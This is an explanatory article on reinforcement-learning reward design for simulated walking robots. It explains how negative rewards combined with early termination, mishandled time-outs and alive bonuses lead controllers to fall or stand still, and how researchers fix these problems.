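# Early termination in locomotion training: how negative total rewards teach simulated robots to fall, and what the fixes change

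## Why ending an episode can pay: rewards, falls and discounting

Early termination is a common shortcut in teaching simulated robots to walk. Engineers train the robot's controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements in a physics simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. At first the robot falls constantly. Each time, the simulator ends the attempt early and sets the robot back on its feet, because a robot lying on its side produces little data about walking. This usually makes training much faster.

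Many of the reward terms in locomotion training are penalties for things like effort, jerky motion or knocking a knee against a step. A fall ends the episode, and the penalties stop with it. If the penalties outweigh the rewards for walking, ending the episode early gives a better total than carrying on, and training can produce a robot that throws itself to the ground.

### Policies, episodes and returns

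Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating thousands of copies of it at once on a single graphics processor. The controller, or policy, is a neural network that takes in the robot's joint angles, its velocities and some measurements of the terrain, and outputs a target position for each joint 50 times per simulated second. After each step the simulator computes a reward, a single number that is here a weighted sum of nine terms, with positive terms for things like following the commanded velocity and negative ones for things like joint torque and collisions. An episode is a run from one reset to the next. It can end in a termination, when the robot's body hits something, or in a time-out, after 20 seconds (1,000 steps).

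The learner maximizes the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, to 0.99. At that setting, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the robot keeps following its current policy. Their learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate these values.

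After a termination, the sum of rewards stops. Mathematically, this is the same as the robot entering a state that it can never leave and in which it earns nothing. A fall therefore has a value of zero, although nobody wrote that zero into the reward function. Whether zero is a punishment depends on what the robot would have earned by staying up. Falling leaves it worse off if that future was worth +2, but better off if it was worth −1.

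Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the same thing for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly and always picks the action of highest value. They defined death as receiving no further observations, and showed that it is equivalent to a permanent state with reward 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] alone reverses the agent's behavior. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using this as a safety device, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but conceded that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

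### The arithmetic of a constant reward

Suppose a robot earns the same reward r at every step and stays up for T steps. Its return is

G = r + γr + γ²r + … + γ^(T−1) r.

Multiply both sides by γ and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the first term and the last, which leaves (1 − γ)G = r − γ^T r, and therefore

G = r(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The factor (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) is always positive and grows with T, levelling off at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A longer episode therefore increases the return when r is positive and decreases it when r is negative.

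By the same sum, adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the return by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), whatever the original rewards were. If episodes never end, the change is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if a fall ends the episode, T depends on the policy. A positive constant then raises the return more for policies that stay up longer, while a negative one lowers their return more. An alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step without a fall, is a positive constant of this kind, added deliberately.

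The asymmetry arises because the rewards after the fall remain zero. If the designer could add c to those as well, every policy would again gain the same c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies would not change.

*DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a minimal example of how the sign of the reward determines whether an agent should end an episode. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should end the episode immediately. The tasks differ only by a constant 2 in the reward per step. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending episodes will do well on EarlyTerm− and badly on EarlyTerm+, so a good score on a single task of this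 kind is weak evidence that an algorithm learns well.

Designers don't always choose the constant in a reward function. When programmers fit the function to people's preferences between pieces of behavior, the data can leave the constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that when episodes vary in length, an arbitrary choice of constant can determine whether termination is desirable. One remedy it describes is to explicitly add endless transitions from the ended state to itself, each with a reward of 0.

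### Falling as the best policy, and falling as a trap

Take an invented robot, with γ at 0.99 and 50 steps per second. Early in training its policy is clumsy. It earns a little for moving roughly the right way and loses a little more in penalties, for a net −0.01 per step. A skilled policy, which the learner has not found yet, would net +0.02. The formula gives these returns:

| Steps upright | Simulated time | Clumsy policy (−0.01 per step) | Skilled policy (+0.02 per step) |
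|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 s | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| 100 | 2 s | −0.63 | +1.27 |
| 1,000 | 20 s | −1.00 | +2.00 |

For the clumsy robot, staying up is worth about −1.0 and falling after ten steps about −0.10, so it does better by falling. But falling is only a local optimum. It scores higher than similar policies but lower than the best policy, a skilled gait worth +2.0, which is much less similar to it.

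Algorithms like PPO improve a policy through small changes that raise the return, and a clumsy robot can raise its return by walking better or by falling sooner. Falling sooner takes no skill, while the gait has to shed about nine tenths of its losses before staying up is worth as much as falling at ten steps. Once the robot reliably falls within ten steps, an eleventh step upright lowers the return by another 0.009, and the learner stops collecting data on anything that happens later, including the states in which walking would begin to be worthwhile. The critic doesn't correct this because it estimates returns under the current policy, which leaves out the returns of any better gait that more training might produce.

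In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues plotted how total reward varies with the control parameters. They found that early termination removes some false optima, such as resting on the ground with zero effort, but adds new ones if rewards can go negative. They thought earlier literature had not stressed this danger enough.

If the penalties are heavier by 0.03 per step, the skilled gait nets −0.01 per step and the clumsy one −0.04. If the skilled gait is the best there is, staying up can't return more than −1.0, and the sooner the robot falls, the closer its return is to zero. Falling is therefore optimal under the objective as written, so more training will not help, and a better algorithm will only learn to fall more reliably.

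Training logs can look the same whether falling is only a local optimum or the true optimum, with short episodes and returns a little below zero. If it is only a local optimum, the objective is sound, and it may be enough to start from a policy that can already walk or to phase in the penalties after the robot has learned to stay up. If it is the true optimum, those measures only delay the falling, and the designer has to change the rewards. A simple check is to use the current reward function to score any policy that walks acceptably. If its net reward per step is positive, immediate falling cannot be the best policy overall.

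With discounting, the same reward function can make walking optimal from a standing start and falling optimal after a bad stumble, because rewards that come after a long recovery count for less. Suppose a push knocks a skilled robot off balance (Rudin and colleagues pushed theirs every ten seconds to teach a stable stance). The robot needs n steps to recover, at −0.01 each, before it goes back to earning +0.02 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying up is worth −(1 − γ^n) + 2γ^n, or 3γ^n − 1. Falling is worth zero, so staying up is better only while n is less than about 110. If recovery takes longer than 2.2 seconds, the best policy falls immediately, even though it walks well the rest of the time. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the limit to about 1,100 steps.

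### Why a time-out is not a fall

In the training code, a time-out resembles a fall because the episode ends and the simulator resets the robot. But the robot was still walking and would have continued. The 20-second limit exists only to give the learner fresh starting points. An algorithm that treats the time-out as a termination assigns a value of zero to a good state.

If the algorithm counts a time-out as a fall, the critic undervalues the skilled policy. In the middle of an episode, the critic's training target for a state is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, or 0.02 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.0. On the last step before the time limit, the target is only the reward, 0.02. The robot's posture can be identical in both cases and the critic's inputs include no clock, so the critic learns an average. If one step in 300 runs into the limit, the average solves v = 0.02 + 0.99 ×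 (299/300) × v, which gives about 1.5 instead of the correct 2.0.

The remedy is bootstrapping, which means using the critic's estimate in place of the missing future rewards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule. When the environment itself ends the episode, as in a fall, the target is the reward r. In every other case, including time-outs, the target is r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the critic's estimate for the state the robot has just reached.

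Pardo and colleagues noticed that the mistake gets worse as training succeeds. A robot that falls early never reaches the time limit, while one that walks well reaches it in every episode, so the false zeros mostly affect good policies. In their experiments, standard PPO often did as well as the corrected version at first, then stopped improving.

They tested bootstrapping on two simulated walkers, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, while test episodes could run for a million. PPO with bootstrapping at time-outs significantly outperformed standard PPO. On Hopper, even training episodes of 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, were enough to produce a policy that hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. Because such short episodes end before the later rewards arrive, training relies on the critic's estimate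 of those rewards at the cut-off.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, and then zero is the right value for whatever comes after it. Pardo and colleagues also trained a Hopper that had 300 steps to earn its reward and received the time remaining as an input. It learned to leap forward just before the end and fall, which they called a "photo finish". The fall lost it no reward because the episode was about to end. They also describe a two-state problem in which the same reasoning applies to penalties. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0. Jumping to the second gives a reward of 1 once, then a penalty of 1 at every later step, with no way back. The best plan is to wait until the last step and jump, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives.

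*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) used another algorithm, TD3, to compare the two treatments of time-outs on four walkers in the Bullet simulator, averaging ten runs for each. Bootstrapping brought significant improvements, especially for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. HalfCheetah has no fall condition, so every episode ends in a time-out that could be wrongly treated as a true termination.

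Rudin and colleagues reasoned that the critic can learn to predict a fall but not a time-out, because the observations don't include how much of the episode has passed. They trained ANYmal on flat and rough ground, with and without bootstrapping at time-outs. On both terrains, bootstrapping made the critic's error much lower and raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Learning could still succeed without it, which may be one reason so many people overlooked the problem.

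Software also made time-outs hard to distinguish from true terminations. Gym, the standard interface between simulators and learning algorithms, used to report the end of an episode with a single flag, "done", and recorded the cause in a separate field that many programmers never read. Rudin and colleagues had to modify the interface to detect time-outs. Since version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have reported "terminated" and "truncated" separately. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that, of the top four tutorials that a Google search returned in July 2022 for DQN, a widely taught algorithm, only one made the distinction correctly.

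The choice of which endings count as terminations can matter more than the reward function. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing policy while an expert stands by to stop it when it goes wrong. The aim was to reduce stops without straying too far from the original behavior. When every stop counted as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even in a run where the added reward was always zero and stops carried no explicit penalty, because termination still cut off future value. The fix was to treat a stop like a time-out, which changed the critic's target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is the penalty for an intervention.

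Handling time-outs correctly does not stop a robot from falling on purpose, and it slightly strengthens the incentive when the robot loses reward at every step. Suppose the clumsy policy receives −0.01 per step and a time limit cuts in every 300 steps. If the algorithm counts time-outs as falls, the critic's estimate for staying up settles near −0.75, because each time-out appears to end the penalties. With bootstrapping, the estimate is −1.0, which is the true value of staying up, so a fall avoids a larger expected loss.

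## A pendulum trained on costs: the false optimum made visible

A walking policy can have millions of parameters, so nobody can plot its return against all of them to see where falling raises the return. Hämäläinen and colleagues studied a much simpler system, an inverted pendulum, which is a rod that must balance upright on a pivot. Their controller has a single parameter, so they could plot the whole objective as a curve, with and without early termination.

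### The pendulum and its cost

The pendulum's state is its angle α from upright, in radians, and its angular velocity ω. At each step a motor applies a torque τ, and the simulator updates the state:

ω ← ω + 0.1 × (τ + 0.0981 sin α)

α ← α + 0.1 × ω

The sine term represents gravity. Each step has a cost of α² + wτ², which is zero only when the pendulum is upright and the motor is off. The weight w sets how heavily effort is penalized and equals 1 unless stated otherwise. The learner minimizes the total undiscounted cost over the episode, which is the same as maximizing the total reward when each step's reward is −(α² + wτ²). That reward is never positive. Quadratic costs like this remain common for balancing tasks, according to *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026).

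The controller sets the torque in proportion to the angle, τ = θα. The torque pushes the pendulum back toward upright when θ is negative and further over when θ is positive. For each value of θ, Hämäläinen and colleagues averaged the cost over ten episodes that began at different angles.

They also optimized the torques directly, without a controller, for a pendulum that starts upright. With 100 steps there are 100 torques, too many dimensions to plot, so they used a technique from neural network research. They started from the best solution x* (here, all torques zero) and drew two random perpendicular directions, u and v. They then computed the cost at x* + pu + qv for a grid of values of p and q and plotted the results as a surface, which shows a two-dimensional slice through the 100-dimensional objective.

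Without termination, the curve for the controller has two low points. The true optimum is at about θ = −0.1, where the motor's push nearly cancels gravity when the pendulum is near upright. The false optimum is near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. This saves effort, but hanging straight down incurs a cost of π², or about 9.9, at every step. A larger w makes the difference between the two low points smaller relative to their surroundings, so a search is more likely to settle in the wrong one. The humanoid equivalent is lying still on the ground, which Hämäläinen and colleagues say is easy to elicit by penalizing effort too heavily.

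### What termination removes and what it adds

Next they ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2.0 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. The pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position, and the false optimum there disappeared. But a new one appeared near θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning until the episode ends.

The equations show why. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest, at a tilt of either 0.5 or 1.0 radians, and the episode lasts 200 steps unless it terminates. The total costs are roughly:

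| Controller | Start at 0.5 radians | Start at 1.0 radians |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −0.1: stays up for all 200 steps | 27 | 72 |
| θ = 0: motor off, falls on its own | 80 | 90 |
| θ = 0.5: motor pushes it over | 40 | 41 |

If the pendulum is going to fall anyway, a faster fall lowers the total cost. From 0.5 radians, pushing it over ends the episode after 27 steps instead of about 70. A much larger θ would end it sooner, but the extra torque would add more cost than the saved steps remove. A learner that starts with the motor off and changes θ a little at a time will therefore drift toward 0.5. Small changes in the other direction only slow the fall and raise the cost, even though the better optimum is in that direction.

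From 1.0 radians, pushing the pendulum over has the lowest total cost of the three options. There is no discounting here, unlike in the earlier example of a robot that does best to fall after a bad stumble. Falling is the best option partly because the controller reacts only to the angle, so it can't damp the motion and never brings the pendulum to rest upright. A controller that also reacted to the velocity could bring it to rest upright from 1.0 radians at a total cost of about 15, compared with 41 for falling. Whether falling is optimal therefore depends on which policies the learner can represent, as well as on the reward.

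The slices through the 100 torques showed the same pattern. Termination added false optima when combined with costs, but made the surface more convex (closer to a single bowl or hill) when combined with non-negative rewards.

Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted two remedies for the controller, an alive bonus and a switch from costs to non-negative rewards, and both removed the false optimum at θ = 0.5. They also suggested a termination penalty but did not plot it. In the example that starts at 1.0 radians, pushing the pendulum over lowers the total cost by 31 but ends the episode 183 steps early. An alive bonus of more than about 0.17 per step, or a single termination penalty of more than 31, would therefore make staying up the better choice. Both thresholds depend on the starting angle and the cost weights, so the designer has to tune the bonus or penalty. By default, they suggest using termination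 with non-negative rewards, which need no such tuning.

### Turning costs into rewards

The non-negative reward comes from exponentiating each part of the cost:

reward = exp(−α²) + w exp(−τ²)

Each exponential is 1 when its error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows. With w = 1, the reward at each step is therefore between 0 and 2, so ending an episode early can never raise the return.

For a small cost c, exp(−c) is approximately 1 − c, which is the original negative reward plus an alive bonus of 1. When the cost is large, 1 − c becomes negative but exp(−c) flattens out just above zero. This flattening changes which motions score best, even among motions of equal length:

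| Motion | Cost at each step | Total cost | Total of exp(−cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly off throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.43 |
| Perfect, then one lurch | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3.0 | 3.05 |

Minimizing cost favors the first motion, while maximizing the exponentiated reward favors the second. If the lurch were ten times worse, the second motion's total cost would rise to 30, but its total reward would fall only to 3.00. A motion with no error is best under both objectives, but they can rank motions differently whenever some error is unavoidable, as it usually is for a walking robot.

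When the terms are exponentiated separately, a pendulum that hangs down with its motor off gets almost nothing for its angle but the full 1 for using no torque, which is half the maximum reward. Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the sum by optimizing only some of the terms. On the pendulum, termination prevents this exploit because the episode ends before the pendulum can hang down.

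The sign of the reward, rather than the shape of its curve, removes the incentive to terminate. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) presents PILCO, a learning method that uses almost the same curve upside down, as a cost of 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the target and σ sets the width. The paper gives two reasons for using this instead of a quadratic cost, which tends to focus on the worst deviation in a predicted motion and gives less useful gradients early in training, when predictions are uncertain. PILCO's swing-up tasks ran for a fixed 2.5 seconds, so the cost created no incentive to end early, but it would favor falling early if a fall ended the episode.

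Exponentiation also slowed learning. Hämäläinen and colleagues compared costs with exponentiated rewards using CMA-ES, an optimizer that samples candidate solutions around its current guess, ranks them and moves toward the better ones. They ran it ten times per condition with 100 candidates per round, and the distance to the known best solution shrank more slowly with the rewards. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the slowdown has to come from the changed ranking, not the smaller range of the rewards. The slices did show additional ridges in the reward surface for short episodes. We can learn little about termination from this comparison, because the published curves leave it out. It made little difference to the optimizer on such a simple problem.

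The pendulum study took the exponentiated reward from *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human motion. Its imitation reward is a weighted sum of four exponentials, for joint angles, joint velocities, the positions of hands and feet, and the center of mass. The weights add up to 1, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. A multiplier inside each exponential sets how quickly the term shrinks as the error grows. For the center of mass, the term is exp(−10d²), with d in meters, so a 10-centimeter error gives 0.90 of the maximum and a 50-centimeter error gives 0.08. For the hands and feet, the multiplier is 40, and a single hand 50 centimeters out of place reduces the term to almost zero.

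Recent humanoid controllers often exponentiate only the tracking errors. *BeyondMimic* (2025) adds a few ordinary penalties to its exponentiated terms. *∇Mimic* (2026) does the same, with tracking terms that give at most 0.1 per step and unbounded penalties for things like abrupt changes of action. Penalties outside the exponentials can make the total reward negative again when tracking is poor, as it is early in training, which removes the guarantee that a robot can never gain by falling. *∇Mimic* also applies a termination penalty during training.

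### From the pendulum to a humanoid

Hämäläinen and colleagues repeated the termination experiment on a simulated humanoid with 16 joints, taken from the Unity game engine's machine-learning toolkit. An episode terminated when any body part other than the feet touched the ground. They optimized fixed action sequences that lasted up to ten seconds and contained up to 5,850 numbers, and also used PPO to train a neural network policy with more than two million parameters. In both cases, the slices around the best solution they found were smoother and had fewer false optima with termination than without.

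This supports the first half of the pendulum result, that termination removes false optima, but it hardly tests the second half. Unity's documentation for its humanoid walker lists three positive reward terms (for speed toward the goal, head height and facing the right way) and one small penalty for moving the head at a different velocity from the body. So the humanoid probably earned positive rewards most of the time and had little to gain by falling.

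Slices can also miss false optima. In tests on simple mathematical functions, Hämäläinen and colleagues found that a second optimum became harder to see as the number of dimensions grew, because a random plane through the first optimum tends to pass farther from the second. With two million parameters, a policy that dives to the ground could be a strong false optimum and never appear in the slice. Roughness in a slice is more trustworthy, since a slice through a convex objective is always convex. The curve for the pendulum's controller avoids the problem of missed optima because the controller has only one parameter.

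*DeepMimic* has stronger evidence that termination helps a humanoid when rewards can't go negative, because it measured the finished policies. It trained policies with and without termination, then tested all of them with termination switched off. The backflip policy scored 0.79 out of a maximum of 1 when trained with termination and 0.38 without. Without termination, a character could fall over and mime the motion while lying on the ground, which earned part of the reward. For walking, termination made almost no difference (0.980 with it, 0.974 without). Most of these figures come from a single training run.

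The pendulum example shows that combining termination with costs can create a false optimum, but not how often a legged robot will end up in one. The pendulum's reward is at best zero, while a walking robot usually has a task reward that may outweigh its penalties. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) trained three standard simulated walkers, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, after removing their alive bonus. The remaining reward still favored forward speed and penalized effort, so it could go negative. Both learning algorithms in the study learned to walk or hop with early termination, and neither succeeded without it.

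## The alive bonus and robots that stand still: the MuJoCo and PyBullet walkers

The walkers in that study normally come with an alive bonus, and most published scores for them include it. They belong to a set of benchmarks, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, that researchers have used since 2016 to compare learning algorithms. Four of the robots can fall: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, which has two legs, two arms and 17 motors. They lose the rest of the bonus if they fall early, but they can also collect it by standing still.

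### What the benchmarks pay for staying up

All four robots have a reward of the same form at each step:

reward = alive bonus + w × forward speed − effort penalty

Speed is in meters per second, and the effort penalty is a weight times the sum of the squared motor commands. Ant and Humanoid also have a penalty for contact forces. Episodes time out after 1,000 steps. The values below come from the Farama Foundation's pages *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* in the current Gymnasium documentation.

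| Robot | Alive bonus per step | Reward per step for moving at 1 m/s | Largest possible effort penalty per step | Main fall condition | Duration of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | Height below 0.7 m, or torso tilted more than 0.2 radians | 8 s |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | Height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or torso tilted more than 1 radian | 8 s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 4 | Height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 50 s |
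| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.27 | Height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 15 s |

For Hopper and Walker2d, the bonus is more than 150 times the largest effort penalty, far more than is needed to cancel it. Humanoid would have to run at 4 m/s for its forward reward to match its bonus. Ant is the only one of the four whose effort penalty can outweigh the bonus. If its eight motor commands are uniformly random, as they might be early in training, the effort penalty averages 1.33 per step against a bonus of 1, so an untrained Ant can still gain by ending the episode.

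HalfCheetah, which never terminates, has no alive bonus, since a constant would not change the ranking of its policies.

In older versions of these environments, a robot received the bonus even on steps when it counted as fallen. The episode normally ends on that step, so the robot received one extra bonus per fall. Version 5 gives the bonus only on steps when the robot has not fallen, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that this speeds up learning.

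### A random search that learned to stand

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained these robots with a method much simpler than PPO. Their policy is a single matrix that converts the robot's observations into motor commands, with no neural network and no randomness. In each round, the method picks several random changes to the matrix. It runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, then moves the matrix toward the versions that scored higher. The score is the episode's total reward, without discounting.

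With the alive bonus, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima. Finding a policy that walks requires trying ones that fall early, and the bonus discourages this. Mania and colleagues did not report how often the robots ended up standing.

The Humanoid earns about 83 points for each meter it moves forward, as much as it earns by standing for 17 time steps, or a quarter of a second. If it stands for the whole episode, it earns nearly 5,000. If a change to the matrix makes it step forward and fall after 200 time steps, it loses 4,000 points of alive bonus, and would have to cover 48 meters in those three seconds to make up the difference. The search therefore moves the matrix away from that change, even if the step forward was a good one.

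The bonus also makes scores harder to interpret. Researchers often compare algorithms by counting the episodes each needs to reach a set score. For Humanoid, Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 2,500 and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues argued that neither was a meaningful test of locomotion. A Humanoid that stands still passes 2,500 halfway through the episode. Reaching 5,280 takes only about 3.4 meters of forward movement in 15 seconds, plus a little more to offset the effort penalty. The robot can cover part of that distance by toppling forward at the very end.

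Mania and colleagues instead used a threshold of 6,000, which requires the robot to travel about 12 meters at an average of 0.8 m/s. Their best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500, although up to 5,000 of those points came from the alive bonus.

To get the robots moving, they subtracted the bonus during training and put it back when they scored the finished policies. The search therefore optimized forward speed minus penalties, while the published scores also counted time upright. They repeated the training with 100 different random seeds. About 70 percent of the runs succeeded on each robot except Walker2d, where only 20 percent did. Some of the slower runs produced Humanoids that hopped on one leg or moved in a swirling motion.

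Without the bonus, a standing Humanoid earns slightly less than zero because of the effort penalty, so falling immediately would score a little better than standing. This incentive did little harm because the reward for moving forward is much larger than the effort penalty.

Mania and colleagues conjectured that the benchmarks included the alive bonus to help train stochastic policies, which choose each motor command partly at random. PPO trains policies of this kind. The randomness keeps the robot moving, so it can't stand perfectly still as it could under a deterministic policy. Mania and colleagues did not test this explanation.

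### When walking is worth the risk

A simple model shows how large a bonus has to be before standing beats walking. Suppose standing is perfectly safe and earns the bonus c at every step. Its return is c/(1 − γ). Walking earns c + g, where g is the forward reward minus the extra effort, but the robot has a probability h of falling at each step. The value of walking, W, satisfies

W = c + g + γ(1 − h)W.

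The robot earns c + g now. With probability 1 − h it is still walking at the next step, and its future is again worth W. Otherwise it has fallen and earns nothing more. Solving for W gives

W = (c + g)/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Walking is better when W is greater than c/(1 − γ). Multiplying out both sides and cancelling the common terms leaves

g > cγh/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the probability of a fall times the future bonus the robot would lose by falling, γc/(1 − γ). This is why an alive bonus can act like a termination penalty.

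With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, g must exceed 0.99c. Walker2d earns a reward of 1 per step for each meter per second of forward speed. With its usual bonus of 1, it has to walk at about 1 m/s to do better than standing still, ignoring the penalty for effort. With a bonus of 5, it would have to move at about 5 m/s, which is a fast run for a person.

A fall probability of 0.01 per step means one fall every 100 steps on average, or less than a second of walking for Walker2d. A better gait that falls once in 1,000 steps needs a speed of only about 0.1 m/s to beat standing still with a bonus of 1, and 0.5 m/s with a bonus of 5. Skilled walking is therefore still the better policy even with the larger bonus, but standing beats the clumsy gaits that a learner has to go through first. Standing then traps the learner in the same way that falling trapped the clumsy robot with a net-negative reward.

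Giving future rewards more weight makes standing still harder to beat. Raising γ to 0.999 helped the stumbling robot in the earlier example, but here it raises the required g from 0.99c to 9.99c, because a fall loses more of the future bonus. Mania and colleagues' search didn't discount at all. Over 1,000 steps, standing earns 1,000c, while a gait with h = 0.01 lasts about 100 steps and earns about 100(c + g), so walking is better only if g exceeds 9c. For Humanoid, that is 45 per step, which would take a speed of 36 m/s.

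The model can also express their conjecture about stochastic policies. If random motor commands give a standing robot its own probability s of falling at each step, the condition becomes

g > cγ(h − s)/(1 − γ + γs).

If s is 0.005, half of h, the required g drops from 0.99c to 0.33c. If standing is as risky as walking, any positive g is enough. Noise probably makes walking riskier too, but the bonus favors standing only to the extent that standing is safer.

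### Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D in PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet simulator, with alive bonuses of 0, 1 (the default) and 5, averaging ten runs for each. They tested every policy without the bonus, because a robot with a bonus of 5 could otherwise have scored up to 5,000 by standing still.

The default alive bonus of 1 did significantly better than bonuses of 0 and 5. With no bonus, the learner had too much difficulty finding a basic gait and got stuck on falling forward. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced but never took a step.

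The falls at zero bonus don't have to be an escape from penalties. Falling forward moves the body forward, and the robot earns reward for that. An example with invented numbers shows how the three bonuses change the comparison. Suppose moving at 1 m/s earns 1 per step, effort is free and γ is 0.99:

| Policy | Return with no bonus | Return with a bonus of 1 | Return with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
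| Fall forward at 1 m/s over 50 steps | 39 | 79 | 237 |
| Stand still | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Walk at 1 m/s, falling once per 100 steps on average | 50 | 101 | 302 |
| Walk at 1 m/s, falling once per 1,000 steps on average | 91 | 182 | 546 |

Skilled walking has the highest return with all three bonuses. With no bonus, falling forward gets most of the clumsy walk's return and takes much less skill. With a bonus of 1, standing is better than falling, and the clumsy walk is slightly better than standing. With a bonus of 5, a robot that has learned to stand would lose about 40 percent of its return by switching to the clumsy walk.

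Scores from another experiment by Reda and colleagues give a rough idea of how good the walk has to be. Walker2D averaged about 2,460 per episode with the default bonus of 1, so if it stayed up for all 1,000 steps, about 1.5 per step came from walking. By the inequality, a gait that earns 1.5 per step from walking beats standing once it lasts about 70 steps on average with a bonus of 1, or about 340 steps with a bonus of 5. A beginner's gait that earns only 0.3 per step would need to last about 330 steps with a bonus of 1 and about 1,650 with a bonus of 5, which is longer than a whole episode.

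Reda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is necessary, which seems too strong as a general rule. They tested one robot with one algorithm, TD3, and cautioned that other algorithms might behave differently. Mania and colleagues trained all four robots without the bonus, although Walker2d was by far the least reliable. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* also reported successful walkers without it. TD3 explores by adding noise to the motor commands, while Mania and colleagues' random search changes the policy once and then runs it without noise. The different results from TD3 and the random search are therefore compatible with Mania and colleagues' conjecture, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

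The way a policy controls the motors also affects how easily it learns to stand. The standard benchmarks have the policy set each joint's torque directly. Many robot controllers, including the one for ANYmal, have it set a target angle instead, and a simple spring-like controller computes the torque:

τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q̄ is the target angle, q̇ is the joint's velocity, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. A policy that always outputs the same targets can keep the robot standing, because the controller corrects small disturbances. A policy that outputs torques directly has to learn those corrections.

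Reda and colleagues found that using target angles made training more likely to get stuck on standing still, and that Walker2D was affected most. They addressed this without changing the alive bonus. They first trained the robot from a wide range of starting postures, then returned to the usual upright start once it had learned a basic gait. This probably works because no single fixed set of targets can keep the robot up from every starting posture, which makes standing still harder to learn.

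### Scoring without walking in a 2019 competition

A loophole of this kind came up in *Learn to Move: Walk Around*, a competition at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants used the osim-rl simulator to control a model of the human body with 22 muscles, which had to follow commanded velocities. The score added an alive bonus and a reward for footsteps, then subtracted penalties for effort and for deviating from the commanded velocity.

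In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, posted on the simulator's GitHub page, the user luckeciano warned that a controller could earn most of the available reward without leaving its starting position. The footstep reward depended on how long a step lasted, so the model could collect it by stepping on the spot or by taking one footstep that lasted the whole episode. In one test, a single footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity errors.

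luckeciano first thought that the commanded velocity at the starting position was zero, which would have made standing there correct, but withdrew this after checking. The model was therefore disobeying its command and losing little for it. Following the command perfectly would have saved at most those 10 points, while an early fall would have cost most of the 47. In the terms of the inequality, g was small compared with what the robot risked by moving.

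luckeciano asked the organizers to at least change the weights, or the top entries might not walk at all. The reward function for the second round included an additional task bonus. On the final leaderboard, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, the top three teams scored 1,490, 1,347 and 1,304, and the fourth scored 285. The top three did complete the walking task, so standing still did not win, although it is unclear how much the added term contributed to this.

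### Standing still because moving costs too much

A robot can also stand still when the alive bonus is small or absent. If the penalties for moving exceed the reward for moving, g is negative. Standing then earns more reward than walking even if the robot never falls, and changing the bonus does not alter this.

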